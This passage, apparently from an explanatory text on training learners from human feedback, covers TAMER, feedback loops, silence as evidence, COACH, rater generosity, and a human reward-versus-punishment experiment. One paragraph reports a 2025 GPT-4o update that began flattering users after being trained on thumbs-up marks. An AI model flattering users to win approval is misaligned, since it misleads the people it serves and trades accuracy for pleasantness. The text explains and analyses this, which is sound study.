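with no credit for feedback that might come later. On the last tile before the house in the example above, entering the house predicts 1 and stepping into the garden predicts −0.5, so the dog goes in. An agent that counts later feedback in full would prefer the loop, and the loop remains the better choice for any discount factor above about 0.83.

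In a 2015 article, Knox and Stone traced such loops to people's general tendency to give positive feedback. For tasks that end at a goal, they recommended heavy discounting, which makes the learner short-sighted. Such a learner can't work out a route to a praised state by itself and needs feedback along the way. Knox and Stone found that a learner could look further ahead if the task continued after the goal. Reaching the goal then doesn't end the praise, so the agent has less reason to delay. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* used TAMER to teach a physical robot several behaviours without changing the algorithm.

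Robert Loftin and colleagues dealt with a different problem in 2014, which is that trainers often say nothing. A learner that treats feedback as a number takes silence as 0. Their method instead models how often a particular trainer stays silent after a right action, $\mu_+$, and after a wrong one, $\mu_-$. Leaving aside the trainer's mistakes, silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by

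$$\frac{\mu_-}{\mu_+}$$

Suppose a trainer praises 90% of right actions and punishes 30% of wrong ones. Silence then follows 10% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones, so it is seven times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. If the trainer instead punishes 90% of wrong actions and praises only 30% of right ones, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right. In online studies with human trainers, methods that interpreted silence according to the trainer's habits needed less feedback than methods that treated feedback as a numerical reward.

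James MacGlashan and colleagues showed in 2017 that feedback on an action also depends on what the learner usually does. An owner may praise a dog for stopping at the edge of the garden if it normally charges in, and scold it for the same stop if it normally goes straight to the house. Because the trainer judges the action against the learner's current policy, the feedback resembles an advantage. Their algorithm, COACH, uses this feedback in place of the calculated advantage in the ordinary policy-gradient update. If the feedback is an advantage, the method converges to a local optimum. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

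The experiments by Ho and colleagues partly support the assumption that feedback tracks an action's advantage, since praise for correct steps fell as the dog improved. But the advantage of an action that a policy always takes is zero, and teachers were still giving 0.43 after a week of perfect performance. This leftover praise does little harm if the policy is already certain to take the action. It does more harm when trainers also praise mediocre actions, because their feedback then works like a reward with too low a baseline, which Chung and colleagues found can make a policy commit too early. And if a trainer praises every step along the path equally, neither TAMER nor COACH can learn from that praise which way to go.

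### Marks from the users of chatbots

Differences in how generous raters are matter less when they compare two responses to the same prompt, as in the data for DPO, because a rater who likes nearly everything and one who likes almost nothing can still prefer the same response. These differences remain in single marks of approval or disapproval, which KTO can use. If generous raters happen to see most of the answers on one topic, training will favour those answers whatever their quality.

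Users may approve of an answer because it is correct or merely because it is pleasant, and a model trained to earn their approval will learn to give both kinds. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It thought that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Because these changes were made at once, it is unclear how much the marks contributed.

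### When the learner is a person

People also respond unevenly to feedback they receive. In *Reward and punishment act as distinct factors in guiding behavior* (Kubanek, Snyder and Abrams, 2015), 88 students judged which ear had received more clicks or which side of a screen had shown more flashes. The numbers were often so close that the students were unsure. After each choice, they won or lost a token worth 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 cents.

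In an experiment by Kubanek and colleagues, students tended to repeat a choice that had won money, and the tendency grew with the amount. They avoided a choice that had lost money, but they did so equally strongly whether they had lost 5 cents or 25. Under prospect theory's usual curve, losing 25 cents would feel about four times as bad as losing 5. The researchers conclude that reward and punishment are distinct factors in behaviour and that neither is simply a weighted version of the other.

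The size of a win mattered, even though a win of any size means "right". This counts against the explanation that the size of a loss didn't matter because the students read every loss simply as "wrong". The experiment also measured a bias in the next choice more than it measured learning, because the outcome of one trial had no bearing on the next. Losses of up to 25 cents also don't show how people would respond to losing a day's pay.

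The result gives no reason to expect the same asymmetry in a model trained by gradients. In the basic policy update, a penalty of 25 produces an update exactly five times as large as a penalty of 5, and rewards scale the same way. In a GRPO group with only two different scores, normalization removes the effect of their sizes. To reproduce the students' pattern, a developer would have to build it in, for example by replacing every penalty with the same fixed amount after computing the advantages and leaving the rewards as they are. A language model might still imitate the human pattern when a prompt describes wins and losses in words, but the imitation would come from the human-written text it was trained on, not from how penalties change its parameters.
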